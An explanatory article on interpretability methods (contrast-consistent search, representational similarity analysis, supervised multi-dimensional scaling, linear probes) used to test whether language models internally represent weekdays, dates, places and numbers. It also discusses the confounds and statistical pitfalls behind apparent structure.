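# Finding concepts of time, space and number in language models by their relations

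## What does it mean to find a concept by its relations?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Although nobody programs a calendar, an atlas or a number line into it, a trained model can answer questions about dates, places and quantities. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, look for the internal states that represent concepts such as "Tuesday", "Paris" or "seven". One method starts with the relations among these concepts. For example, Tuesday follows Monday, comes two days before Thursday and recurs every seven days. If the distances among seven of a model's internal states match the distances among the days of the week, that is evidence that those states represent the days. The strength of the evidence depends on how much information the researcher supplied beforehand.

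### Activations, probes and interventions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Tuesday" is usually a single token. Each token then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer uses the context to update a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) examined Llama 2 models whose activations have between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. They read the activation at the last token of each name, because long names take up several tokens.

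A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry. The distance between Tuesday and Wednesday inside a model is therefore the distance between two points. The relational geometry of a set of activations is the pattern of distances among them, regardless of where the set as a whole is located.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. For example, a probe trained on labelled activations of weekday names might learn to output the number of the day. A subspace is a small set of directions within the activation space, such as a plane in which the weekdays form a circle. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. A PCA plot of weekday activations may show the days in order, or it may show something else that varies more. In *Hypothesis-Driven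 Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) found that PCA did not readily recover the circle of the year from activations of calendar dates, while a method that used the dates as labels showed it clearly.

In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation while the model runs and observes how the output changes. For example, they might replace the activation of "Tuesday" with that of "Friday" and check whether the model's answer to "What day comes two days after Tuesday?" moves from Thursday to Sunday. Interventions matter because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Probing and intervening may also require different directions. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes the direction that best separates two groups of activations from the direction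 in which an activation must be moved to turn it into its opposite. The two coincide when the property being studied is uncorrelated with everything else the activations encode, which is rare in real text.

### What labels settle in advance

A probe trained on labels finds what the labels define. If the labels are latitudes and longitudes, a good score shows that a linear formula can extract those numbers from the activations, but not that the activations were laid out like a map.

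Gurnee and Tegmark give the counterexample themselves. Suppose a model records, for each place, only which country it belongs to, with a separate direction for every country. A probe could give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude and add up the result. Every place would land at the centre of its country and the plot would look like a rough world map, although the geometry would have come entirely from the labels. (They went on to test for this by withholding whole countries from the probe's training data.)

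Labels also require somebody to know the right answers already and to assume that the model's version of the concept agrees with the human one. A search without labels avoids both requirements, but it still needs a description to distinguish the concept from everything else in the activations, and that description has to come from how the concept behaves.

### A precedent: searching for truth without labels

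Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this with truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, because exactly one of them is true.

The procedure starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". The researcher writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", runs both versions through the model and records the two activations. One difference between them is trivial, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same on the "No" side. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, written *p*(*x*⁺) for the "Yes" version and *p*(*x*⁻) for the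 "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the questions:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{\,p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two numbers sum to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes low confidence. It is small only when at least one of the two numbers is close to zero. The total loss is 0.01 for outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for the uninformative pair 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.9.

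The loss uses no labels, yet CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across ten datasets and five models. Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because its training had included most of the test datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the ends gives an equally consistent probe. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored better in their evaluation.

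Their argument also assumed that few other features of a model's activations would satisfy the same constraint. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued against this assumption with a short proof in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. The two outputs always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is as low as possible even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

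The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews, then applied CCS to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, while many of the probes sorted the prompts by their last word without a mistake. When the researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

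Schouten and Bloem later explained why by training CCS probes with one term of the loss removed, using a mid-depth layer of a Llama 2 model. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81%, and the consistency term alone 60%. The consistency term, which expresses the logical constraint that motivated the method, therefore contributed little to the accuracy. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in tidy datasets the largest remaining variation is often the intended one.

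CCS is still used as a baseline, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false model output. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) stress-tested CCS and newer techniques on Llama 3.1. None was reliable, and most found whichever feature was most salient. Their shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), mentions richer consistency properties as a hope they did not study.

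### Why time, space and number constrain a search more

The truth constraint is weak because it links only the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question. The answer to one question doesn't restrict the answer to any other, so ten questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of answers. Every one of these sets can reach a perfect score, by the proof above.

Ordered concepts must satisfy stricter constraints than truth does. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended CCS from truth to rankings, such as countries by size. Eight items yield 28 pairwise comparisons, and the answers must be consistent with one another. If Russia is larger than Canada and Canada is larger than India, then India cannot be larger than Russia. Across six datasets and two small models, the probes ranked items better than direct prompting did. As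 with truth, the constraints don't determine the direction, because the reversed ranking also satisfies them.

A cycle has distances as well as order. On the seven-day cycle, every day has two days one step away, two at two steps and two at three. There are 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven points, and only 14 preserve all these distances: the seven rotations of the week, each read forwards or backwards. A random arrangement therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of preserving them. These 14 relabellings are the symmetries of the structure. Because they leave every distance unchanged, distances can confirm that seven points form a week but cannot determine which point is Tuesday.

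A successor relation specifies what comes next, so it also gives a direction. For the days of the week, this rules out the seven backward readings and leaves the seven rotations. For the counting numbers, it determines every position, because exactly one number is not the successor of any other, and the rest follow from it in order.

Cities are unevenly spaced, so each tends to have its own set of distances to the others, which helps identify it. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, call the equivalent set of similarities for a concept its "unique signature", and they measured how it becomes more distinctive as the number of concepts grows. They took one set of vectors learned from text and another from images, paired words with pictures in thousands of different ways, and compared the two tables of similarities under each pairing. The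 correlation between how well the tables agreed and how many pairs were correct rose from 0.16 with ten concepts to 0.98 with 300, which made agreement an almost perfect guide to correctness. They also note that if every concept is equally similar to every other, no concept has a signature and the comparison cannot separate one pairing from another.

A linear projection from thousands of dimensions down to two can place seven points in almost any arrangement, including a circle. A researcher who searches for a projection that makes seven activations circular is therefore almost certain to find one, so finding it means little. This problem resembles the objection to CCS. The circle is more meaningful if new activations, from other sentences, fall on it in the right order, or if the researcher did not choose the projection to produce a circle.

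### How much the researcher supplies

Methods in this field differ in how much of the answer they take as input. The target structure is the known arrangement that a researcher compares the model with, such as the seven-step cycle or the map. The correspondence is the assignment of activations to the items in that structure.

| | What the researcher supplies | Methods | What is left to find |
|---|---|---|---|
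| (a) | The coordinates of every item, such as the latitude and longitude of each city | Linear probes | A formula that predicts the coordinates from activations |
| (b) | The distances between named items, such as two steps from Tuesday to Thursday | Representational similarity analysis (RSA); supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) | Whether the activations for those names show matching distances |
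| (c) | A target structure but no correspondence, such as a seven-step cycle and seven unnamed activations | Optimal-transport alignment | Which activation belongs to which item |
| (d) | Nothing until a person inspects the result | Clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder | Groups of directions, in which a person may recognise a concept |

Linear probes, RSA and SMDS all use labels. This is easier to overlook for RSA than for a probe, because RSA only correlates two tables of distances and fits no coordinates. But the row for Tuesday in one table has to be matched with the row for Tuesday in the other, and that requires labels. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) calls RSA a supervised method for this reason. SMDS computes its ideal distances directly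 from the labels. So only some of the work on relational geometry is done without labels, and much of the best-known evidence relies on them.

Optimal-transport alignment searches for the correspondence that makes two sets of distances agree best. It needs labels only afterwards, to count how many items it matched correctly. CCS is the most similar method, because the researcher supplies a rule that the answers must obey but not the answers. However, the researcher must also specify which two activations form a pair.

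The method in the last row of the table requires the least to be specified in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped directions that point in similar ways, then examined each group by looking at PCA plots or by running an automatic test of whether the group splits into simpler parts. They found a circle of weekdays without searching for weekdays specifically. The test can flag such a group for inspection but cannot identify the concept it represents. Engels and colleagues still relied on the names of the days to recognise the circle, because they coloured each point in their plots by the token that had produced it.

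## How is a model's geometry tested against a known structure?

Researchers can test for a structure, such as a circle, by calculating how closely the distances between activations match those the structure predicts, rather than judging a plot by eye. The two main methods are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares the distances directly, and supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS), which first searches for a subspace where they match. That search makes SMDS more sensitive, but also more likely to find a match by chance.

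### Comparing two tables of distances

The idea behind representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from psychology. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that psychologists should check whether similar objects have similar mental representations. A representation need not resemble its object, so the representation of a square does not have to be square. Shepard and Chipman called the match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations a second-order isomorphism.

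Neuroscientists later applied the idea to brain activity. *Representational maps in the brain* describes the best-known case, a 2008 study in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and co-workers compared human brain scans with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. Scans and firing rates have no common unit, but both species saw images of the same kinds of objects, so each data set could be turned into a table of distances between images and the tables compared. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how to test a theory in the same way, by comparing the table of distances it predicts with the measured one.

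To compare a language model's geometry for the days of the week with a known structure, a researcher collects sentences that contain the days and runs them through the model. They record the activation of each day's token at one layer and average over sentences to get one vector per day. They then calculate the distance between every two vectors, which gives a seven-by-seven table. The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so the 21 entries above the diagonal contain all the information. The researcher then builds a second table of the distances between days in the known structure and correlates its 21 entries above the diagonal with those of the first.

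The last step is to estimate how often chance would produce a correlation this high. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, but each day contributes to six of the 21 distances, so one odd activation shifts six entries. The researcher therefore shuffles the names of the days in one table, recalculates the correlation and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the true names do. With seven days, a computer can try all 5,040 orderings. Fourteen of these only rotate or reflect the cycle and give the same correlation as the true order, so the p-value cannot be below 14/5,040, or about 0.003, even for a perfect circle.

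A low p-value does not show that the researcher chose the right target. Suppose the seven vectors form a perfect circle, and the researcher compares it with a straight line from Monday to Sunday:

| Days apart in the Monday-to-Sunday list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance on the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance on the line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

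The line and the cycle give the same distance for 15 of the 21 pairs of days. They differ only on the six pairs that are at least four days apart in the list, most of all on Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the cycle but at opposite ends of the line. Across all 21 pairs, the two sets of distances have a correlation of 0.47, so days arranged in a perfect circle still get a moderate score when tested against a line. That score is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a researcher who tested only the line would report a line. The p-value is 0.044, because 224 of the 5,040 possible orderings of the days reach a correlation of 0.47 and none exceeds it.

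Much cruder patterns can score just as well. If a model recorded only whether a day belongs to the weekend, its distances would correlate with the cycle at 0.23 and with the line at 0.53, which is higher than the perfect circle's score. A single correlation therefore means little until the researcher has compared the same activations with other plausible targets.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small language models on an artificial language. Each input named a shade of one of two colours and a variant of one of four shapes, and the correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The researchers compared the models' geometry with two target tables. One counted how many attributes each pair of inputs shared, and the other recorded only whether the pair had the same label. The geometry's correlation with shared attributes rose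 early in training and then declined, while its correlation with labels increased later, especially in the larger models.

These two target tables are correlated because inputs with the same label share both attributes. With eight equally common labels, the correlation is about 0.71, so a network that kept only the labels would still appear to encode colours and shapes. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-label pairs. Every remaining pair has the same value in the label table, so that table cannot account for any differences among them. The early pattern of shared attributes remained.

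RSA can also show when a structure forms. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) studied the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, at 153 saved stages of training for Pythia 12B and 186 for OLMo 7B. One target came from human ratings of how similar two words are. Another came from grammar, with a distance of 0 between words of the same part of speech and 1 otherwise. The correlation with human ratings was close to its final value within 10,000 training steps. In Pythia, the correlations with most of the grammatical targets peaked after about 15% of training and then settled slightly lower.

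At the end of training, Pythia's vectors correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road". The correlations with grammar were lower. Papadimitriou and Prince expected this because a table of zeros and ones describes a single distinction, while word vectors encode many. They interpret these values by comparing them across targets and training stages, and with a control target that sorts random words into classes of the same sizes as real verb classes.

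### Which distance to compare

The researcher must also decide how to measure the distance between two activations. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the two vectors: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all vectors have length one, the two measures rank pairs identically, because

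$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

A third option is the distance along the manifold, the curve or surface on which the activations lie. It differs greatly from Euclidean (straight-line) distance when the curve bends. If the years 1900 to 1999 were evenly spaced along a horseshoe covering three quarters of a circle, 1900 would be closer to 1999 (1.41 times the radius) than to 1950 (1.85 times the radius) by Euclidean distance. Distance along the horseshoe keeps the years in the right order.

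Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give a condition under which distances along the manifold match those of the concept. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the dates of the year with the number of days separating them. Each value *z* corresponds to one activation φ(*z*), scaled to length one, and the correspondence is continuous. Their main hypothesis is that cosine similarity reflects the feature's distance *d* locally, that is, for values close to each other:

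$$\cos(\phi(z),\phi(z')) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big)$$

Here *g* is an unknown smooth function that decreases near zero. Identical vectors have a cosine of 1, so *g*(0) = 1, and for a small distance *d* the right-hand side is approximately 1 + *g*′(0)*d*². Substituting this into the previous formula gives a Euclidean distance of about √(−2*g*′(0)) times *d* between two neighbouring activations. This factor is the same everywhere on the manifold, and a path along the manifold consists of many such small steps, so the path's length is the same constant times the length of the corresponding path in the feature. This result holds however the manifold bends and however cosine similarity behaves for distant values.

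To estimate distance along the manifold, Modell and colleagues link every activation to its *k* nearest neighbours, with *k* as small as possible while still leaving the network in one piece. The distance between two activations is then the length of the shortest route through the links. The results differ by concept:

- **Dates.** In OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, a model that turns a text into a single vector, the estimated distances between phrases such as "1st January" correlated at 0.97 with distances on a 365-day cycle. Cosine similarity did not follow the cycle for dates that were far apart.
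- **Colours.** In the same model, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. Modell and colleagues call the match in distances only weakly plausible.
- **Years.** In a layer of GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century were in almost perfect order along a curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. The distances did not match the number of years between them, because recent years were further apart.

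For the years, Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of 2019 minus the year as a new target, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation rose to 0.99. But they chose this scale after the plain timeline had failed and tested it on the same activations, so the result would need to be confirmed on another model or century.

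The method also depends on choices researchers make beforehand. For the text embeddings, the distances matched only after Modell and colleagues projected the embeddings onto the first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components were noise, since those components often showed clear structure too. A single false link between distant parts of a manifold can also create a shortcut that ruins the estimates, and the researchers often had to remove such links by hand.

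They also plotted weekday and month activations from Mistral 7B in three dimensions instead of two. The circle, which had looked flat, bent up and down in the third dimension. They suggest the bending helps a model because a linear map can read more functions of a value from a curve that extends through more dimensions.

### Fitting a shape with SMDS

If the weekdays form a circle in two dimensions out of thousands, the remaining dimensions may separate the days for unrelated reasons and hide the circle from RSA. SMDS searches for the dimensions in which a proposed shape appears. Tiblias and colleagues define it as the search for a linear projection *W* that minimises

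$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2$$

Here the *x* are activations, the *y* are their labels, and *d* is the distance that the proposed shape assigns to two labels. For calendar dates the labels run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The distance function for a circle is

$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|$$

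The distance between two dates is the length of a straight line between their points on a circle of radius 1. Dates half a year apart have a distance of 2, the full diameter, while the start and end of the year fall on the same point.

Minimising the loss directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation. They convert the table of ideal distances into coordinates with classical multi-dimensional scaling, a standard way to draw a map from a distance table. Then they fit a regression that predicts those coordinates from the activations. They point out that this regression is an ordinary linear probe. The method is new in that a researcher can supply any table of distances and get a probe for that shape.

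They measure the quality of the fit by its stress on held-out activations, which played no part in fitting *W*:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert W\hat{x}_i-W\hat{x}_j\rVert-\hat{d}_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}\hat{d}_{ij}^{\,2}}$$

A stress *S* of 0 means that all distances match, and projecting every activation onto a single point gives a stress of 1. Tiblias and colleagues report −log *S*, so higher scores are better.

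Their main experiments used three small instruction-tuned models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each prompt described three people and ended with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a name. For example, it gave the dates on which three people took a bus and ended with "The first person that took a bus was". Other prompts concerned durations, clock times, how often something happens, and events of the twentieth century. The researchers recorded activations at the time expression, at the last token of the prompt and at the answer. They fitted every candidate shape to each set, using three dimensions. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.2 3B:

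| Candidate shape | Calendar dates | Durations | Dates, when the question is about a season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.85 | 1.87 | 6.31 |
| Line with logarithmic spacing | 1.23 | **2.94** | 6.23 |
| Half-circle | 2.15 | 2.10 | 6.55 |
| Half-circle with logarithmic spacing | 1.96 | 2.35 | 6.43 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 1.87 | 6.52 |
| Circle measured in steps | 2.21 | 1.73 | 2.92 |
| Equally distant clusters | 0.46 | 1.16 | **6.85** |

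Calendar dates fitted a circle best, even though the prompt asked who came first within a year, which only requires a line. When the prompt contained the same kind of dates but asked for "the only person" who did something in spring, the activations at its last token fitted four clusters, one per season. The shape at the last token therefore depends on the question as well as the date.

Durations and frequencies each fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which days are about as far from weeks as months are from years. Tiblias and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact, because the durations they chose were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. Twentieth-century events fitted a half-circle. The best-fitting shapes were largely the same in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models and in most versions without instruction tuning.

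In a separate experiment on cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface. For Llama 3.2 3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and surface distance 2.12. Under the sphere hypothesis, the distance between two cities is the length of a straight line through the Earth. Surface distance was at a disadvantage in this comparison because a projection into three dimensions can reproduce straight-line distances exactly, but not distances along the surface.

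The leading scores are often close. For calendar dates, the circle beats the half-circle by only 0.12. The circle's score is 2.27, which means a typical error of about a third of the ideal distances if the logarithms are natural. Close scores are expected because the candidate shapes predict similar distances. For seven evenly spaced items, the distances on a straight line and on a half-circle correlate at 0.98.

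In ten-fold cross-validation, the best shape usually did not differ significantly from the next one to three. Tiblias and colleagues then drew 500 random resamples of their data, and the best shape differed significantly from the others on all but one task. Resampling shows that the ranking is stable for these prompts, but it doesn't make the differences between shapes larger. Tiblias and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may hold several equally valid shapes at once.

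### When a fitted circle means nothing

The freedom of a linear projection to put seven points almost anywhere has a simple explanation. Take the seven weekday averages in Llama 3.2 3B, whose activations have 3,072 entries, and draw an arrow from Monday to each of the other six days. Unless the averages satisfy some exact linear relation, the six arrows point in independent directions, and a linear map can send independent directions anywhere. The days can therefore land exactly on a circle in calendar order or, just as easily, in alphabetical order. (The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to the claim that we know only the structure of the physical world.)

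Any linear probe with fewer distinct labels than activation dimensions has the same freedom, including one trained to place weekdays on a circle. A regression map of places has much less freedom if it covers many more places than there are dimensions.

Testing on held-out sentences shows only that *W* did not merely fit the quirks of particular sentences. If all activations of "Tuesday" are close together and far from those of other days, *W* will send a new Tuesday close to the old ones, whatever arrangement it was fitted to produce. The season column of the table shows this. With only four labels, a straight line scored 6.31 on held-out data and four equally distant clusters scored 6.85, although these shapes have little in common.

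Another task was to classify months as warm or cold, so there were only two labels. Six of the seven shapes tied at 6.31. The circle scored 0 because its distance function puts the labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for features with two values.

In a stricter test, the researcher withholds a whole day of the week, fits *W* on the other six and looks at where the seventh lands. If the activations form a circle, it lands in the gap between its neighbours. If the seven averages are all equally far apart, and so contain no weekly order, the simplest projection puts the seventh day close to the centre. The experiment on calendar dates already includes such a test. Its 500 activations are spread over 365 possible dates, so many of the test dates never occur in the training data.

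As another control, Tiblias and colleagues assigned the labels to activations at random and fitted the best shape again. For calendar dates, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.00 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 2.93 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5 3B. For clock times, it fell by only 0.22 in Llama, 0.07 in Qwen and 0.47 in Gemma. This agrees with their finding that clock times formed a circle at the time expression but had no visible organised shape by the end of the prompt.

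A shuffling test for weekdays works better if it keeps all the Tuesday sentences together and shuffles only the names of the seven days. If each sentence gets a random label instead, the Tuesday sentences no longer share a target, and the fit gets much worse even if the weekly order is irrelevant. If shuffling only the names gives an arbitrary order that fits as well as the true one, the circle comes from the fitted projection *W*. PCA plots and RSA avoid this problem because neither fits a projection to the labels.

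### Does a better fit go with better answers?

To test whether the models use the subspaces that SMDS finds, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to activations of Llama 3.2 3B in three tasks that the model answered relatively well. When they added noise at the time expression in the first layer, accuracy fell as the noise increased, even when the noise was confined to two dimensions found by SMDS. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. The interventions had less effect in later layers, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

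The experiment is good evidence that the model depends on the information in those few dimensions. It is weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters, since noise would also damage dates stored in any other arrangement within the same subspace.

The evidence from accuracy is weaker. Across the three Llama models that answered above chance, better-fitting shapes were correlated with higher accuracy (Spearman's ρ = 0.513, *p* = 0.017). Across the three models of the main experiments, the correlation was close to zero (−0.034). Qwen and Gemma formed clear shapes but answered no better than chance, so having the shape was not enough to answer correctly.

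The positive result also pools tasks with very different scores. Questions about seasons score above 6, partly because they have only four labels, while calendar dates score about 2. If season questions are also easier to answer, that difference alone could produce some of the correlation.

### Confounds that imitate a match

RSA can still detect a match for the wrong reason, because the model's distances may follow another property that varies with the target, such as word frequency. Small numbers appear in text more often than large ones, so a model that sorted number words by frequency would seem to have a number line. This concern is realistic because Papadimitriou and Prince found that words with similar frequency ranks gradually moved closer together throughout training. They built a separate target table for frequency, but acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of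 frequency from those of some other properties they tested.

Spelling causes similar problems. "16 January" and "20 January" share a word, so a comparison of spelling alone would place them close together. To check for this, a researcher can drop all pairs of dates from the same month, as Zhao and colleagues dropped pairs with the same label. Any remaining match must come from the order of the months.

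In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) applied RSA to 5,000 nouns in eight models. To guard against a related effect, they left out the vectors from before the first layer, which tend to reflect a word's form more than its meaning in context.

A few oversized dimensions can also dominate the comparison. Suppose two unrelated activations each have 1,000 entries of size 1 with random signs, plus one shared entry of 100. Their cosine similarity is about 0.91, almost all of it due to the shared entry. If the large entry varies from word to word, it can determine the whole distance table, even if it has little influence on the model's output. Schiekiera and colleagues subtract the average vector from every activation before calculating cosines, which removes what all the words share. Papadimitriou and Prince compare the rank order of the entries in two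 vectors instead of their sizes, so no single entry can dominate. They repeated their tests of word meaning with cosine and Euclidean distance and got nearly identical results.

Even a real match may not be specific to the model. Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether a model's answers in word-association tasks reveal the geometry of its activations. The associations improved predictions of the similarities among held-out words beyond what three baselines achieved: FastText, an older set of word vectors; BERT, an earlier language model; and the average geometry of the other seven models. The same standard can be applied to the calendar. If FastText vectors match the seven-day cycle as well as a language model's activations do, the match reflects how people write about weekdays and gives little evidence of what the model has added.

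## Do language models hold maps of places and dates?

A linear formula applied to a language model's activations can place thousands of names on a rough world map or timeline, including names not used to fit the formula. Researchers disagree about whether the activations are arranged like a map or mostly record which country a place is in and which century a person lived in. Simple word statistics, without a language model, also give a blurred version of the map.

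### The Llama 2 experiments

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets, three of places and three of people, works and events, each with a date. The world dataset contains cities, natural features and structures whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The dataset of people contains roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The dataset of events consists of *New York Times* headlines.

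They ran every name through three sizes of Llama 2 and recorded the activation at its last token in each layer. For *n* names, the activations form a matrix *A* with one row per name, and the true coordinates or dates form a matrix *Y*. The probe is a ridge regression, which chooses the weights

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^{\top}A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

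The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. Cross-validation within the training names sets the size of the penalty, λ.

Gurnee and Tegmark then scored each probe on names it had not seen. Their measure, *R*², is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. These are the scores at 60% of each model's depth:

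| Dataset | Names | Predicted value | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
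| Songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Larger models scored higher on every dataset. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Scores were lowest for the New York places, probably because most of them are obscure. A neural network with 256 hidden units did little better than the linear probe and sometimes worse, so the information is available in linear form.

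Asking the 70B model for a place's latitude and longitude before naming the place barely changed the scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them noticeably.

The probe receives the coordinates of its training names, so the relational evidence comes from the names left out of its training. A standard identity allows the prediction for a new activation *a*, written as a row, to take the form

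$$\hat y = aA^{\top}(AA^{\top}+\lambda I)^{-1}Y$$

The product *aA*ᵀ contains the inner products of the new activation with every training activation, and *AA*ᵀ contains those among the training activations. An inner product measures similarity, and is large when two long vectors point the same way. Where the probe places a new town therefore depends only on how similar the town's activation is to the training activations, how similar those are to one another, and where the training places are on the real map. If the probe places unseen towns well, their activations must be related to the training activations in a way that reflects geography. These relations could still be coarse, for instance if the activations of all French towns were similar to one another but didn't reflect where in France each town is.

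### Countries or coordinates?

A high *R*² on these datasets doesn't show that a model represents places more precisely than by country, or dates more precisely than by century. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) predicted the position of each place in the world dataset from its country alone, using the average coordinates of the training places in that country. This gave an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the Llama 2 probes. Using only the century of a person's death to predict the date gave an *R*² of 1.00 after rounding.

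Gurnee and Tegmark had tested for this by withholding one whole country, century or other block at a time from the probe's training data. They measured proximity error, which for Paris is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Paris than the predicted position of Paris is. Random predictions score 0.5, and lower is better. For the 70B model, the average error for a country rose from 0.071 when the probe was trained on other places in that country to 0.164 when it was trained on none. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from random, for New York boroughs. For centuries it hardly changed, from 0.115 to 0.119.

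The simplest version of the country reading, in which the model has only a separate, unrelated direction for each country, is wrong. If it were right, the probe would have learned nothing about a withheld country's direction, and its error would have been close to 0.5. The probes tended to place a withheld country in the right direction from the average location of the training places, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of categories could also produce this result, for example if a withheld country shared a "Southeast Asia" direction with its neighbours.

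They also withheld every name of a given type, such as natural features, to check whether the model kept separate maps for cities and lakes. The 70B model's error on world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model largely uses one map for both. For songs, films and books, the error rose more, from 0.159 to 0.271.

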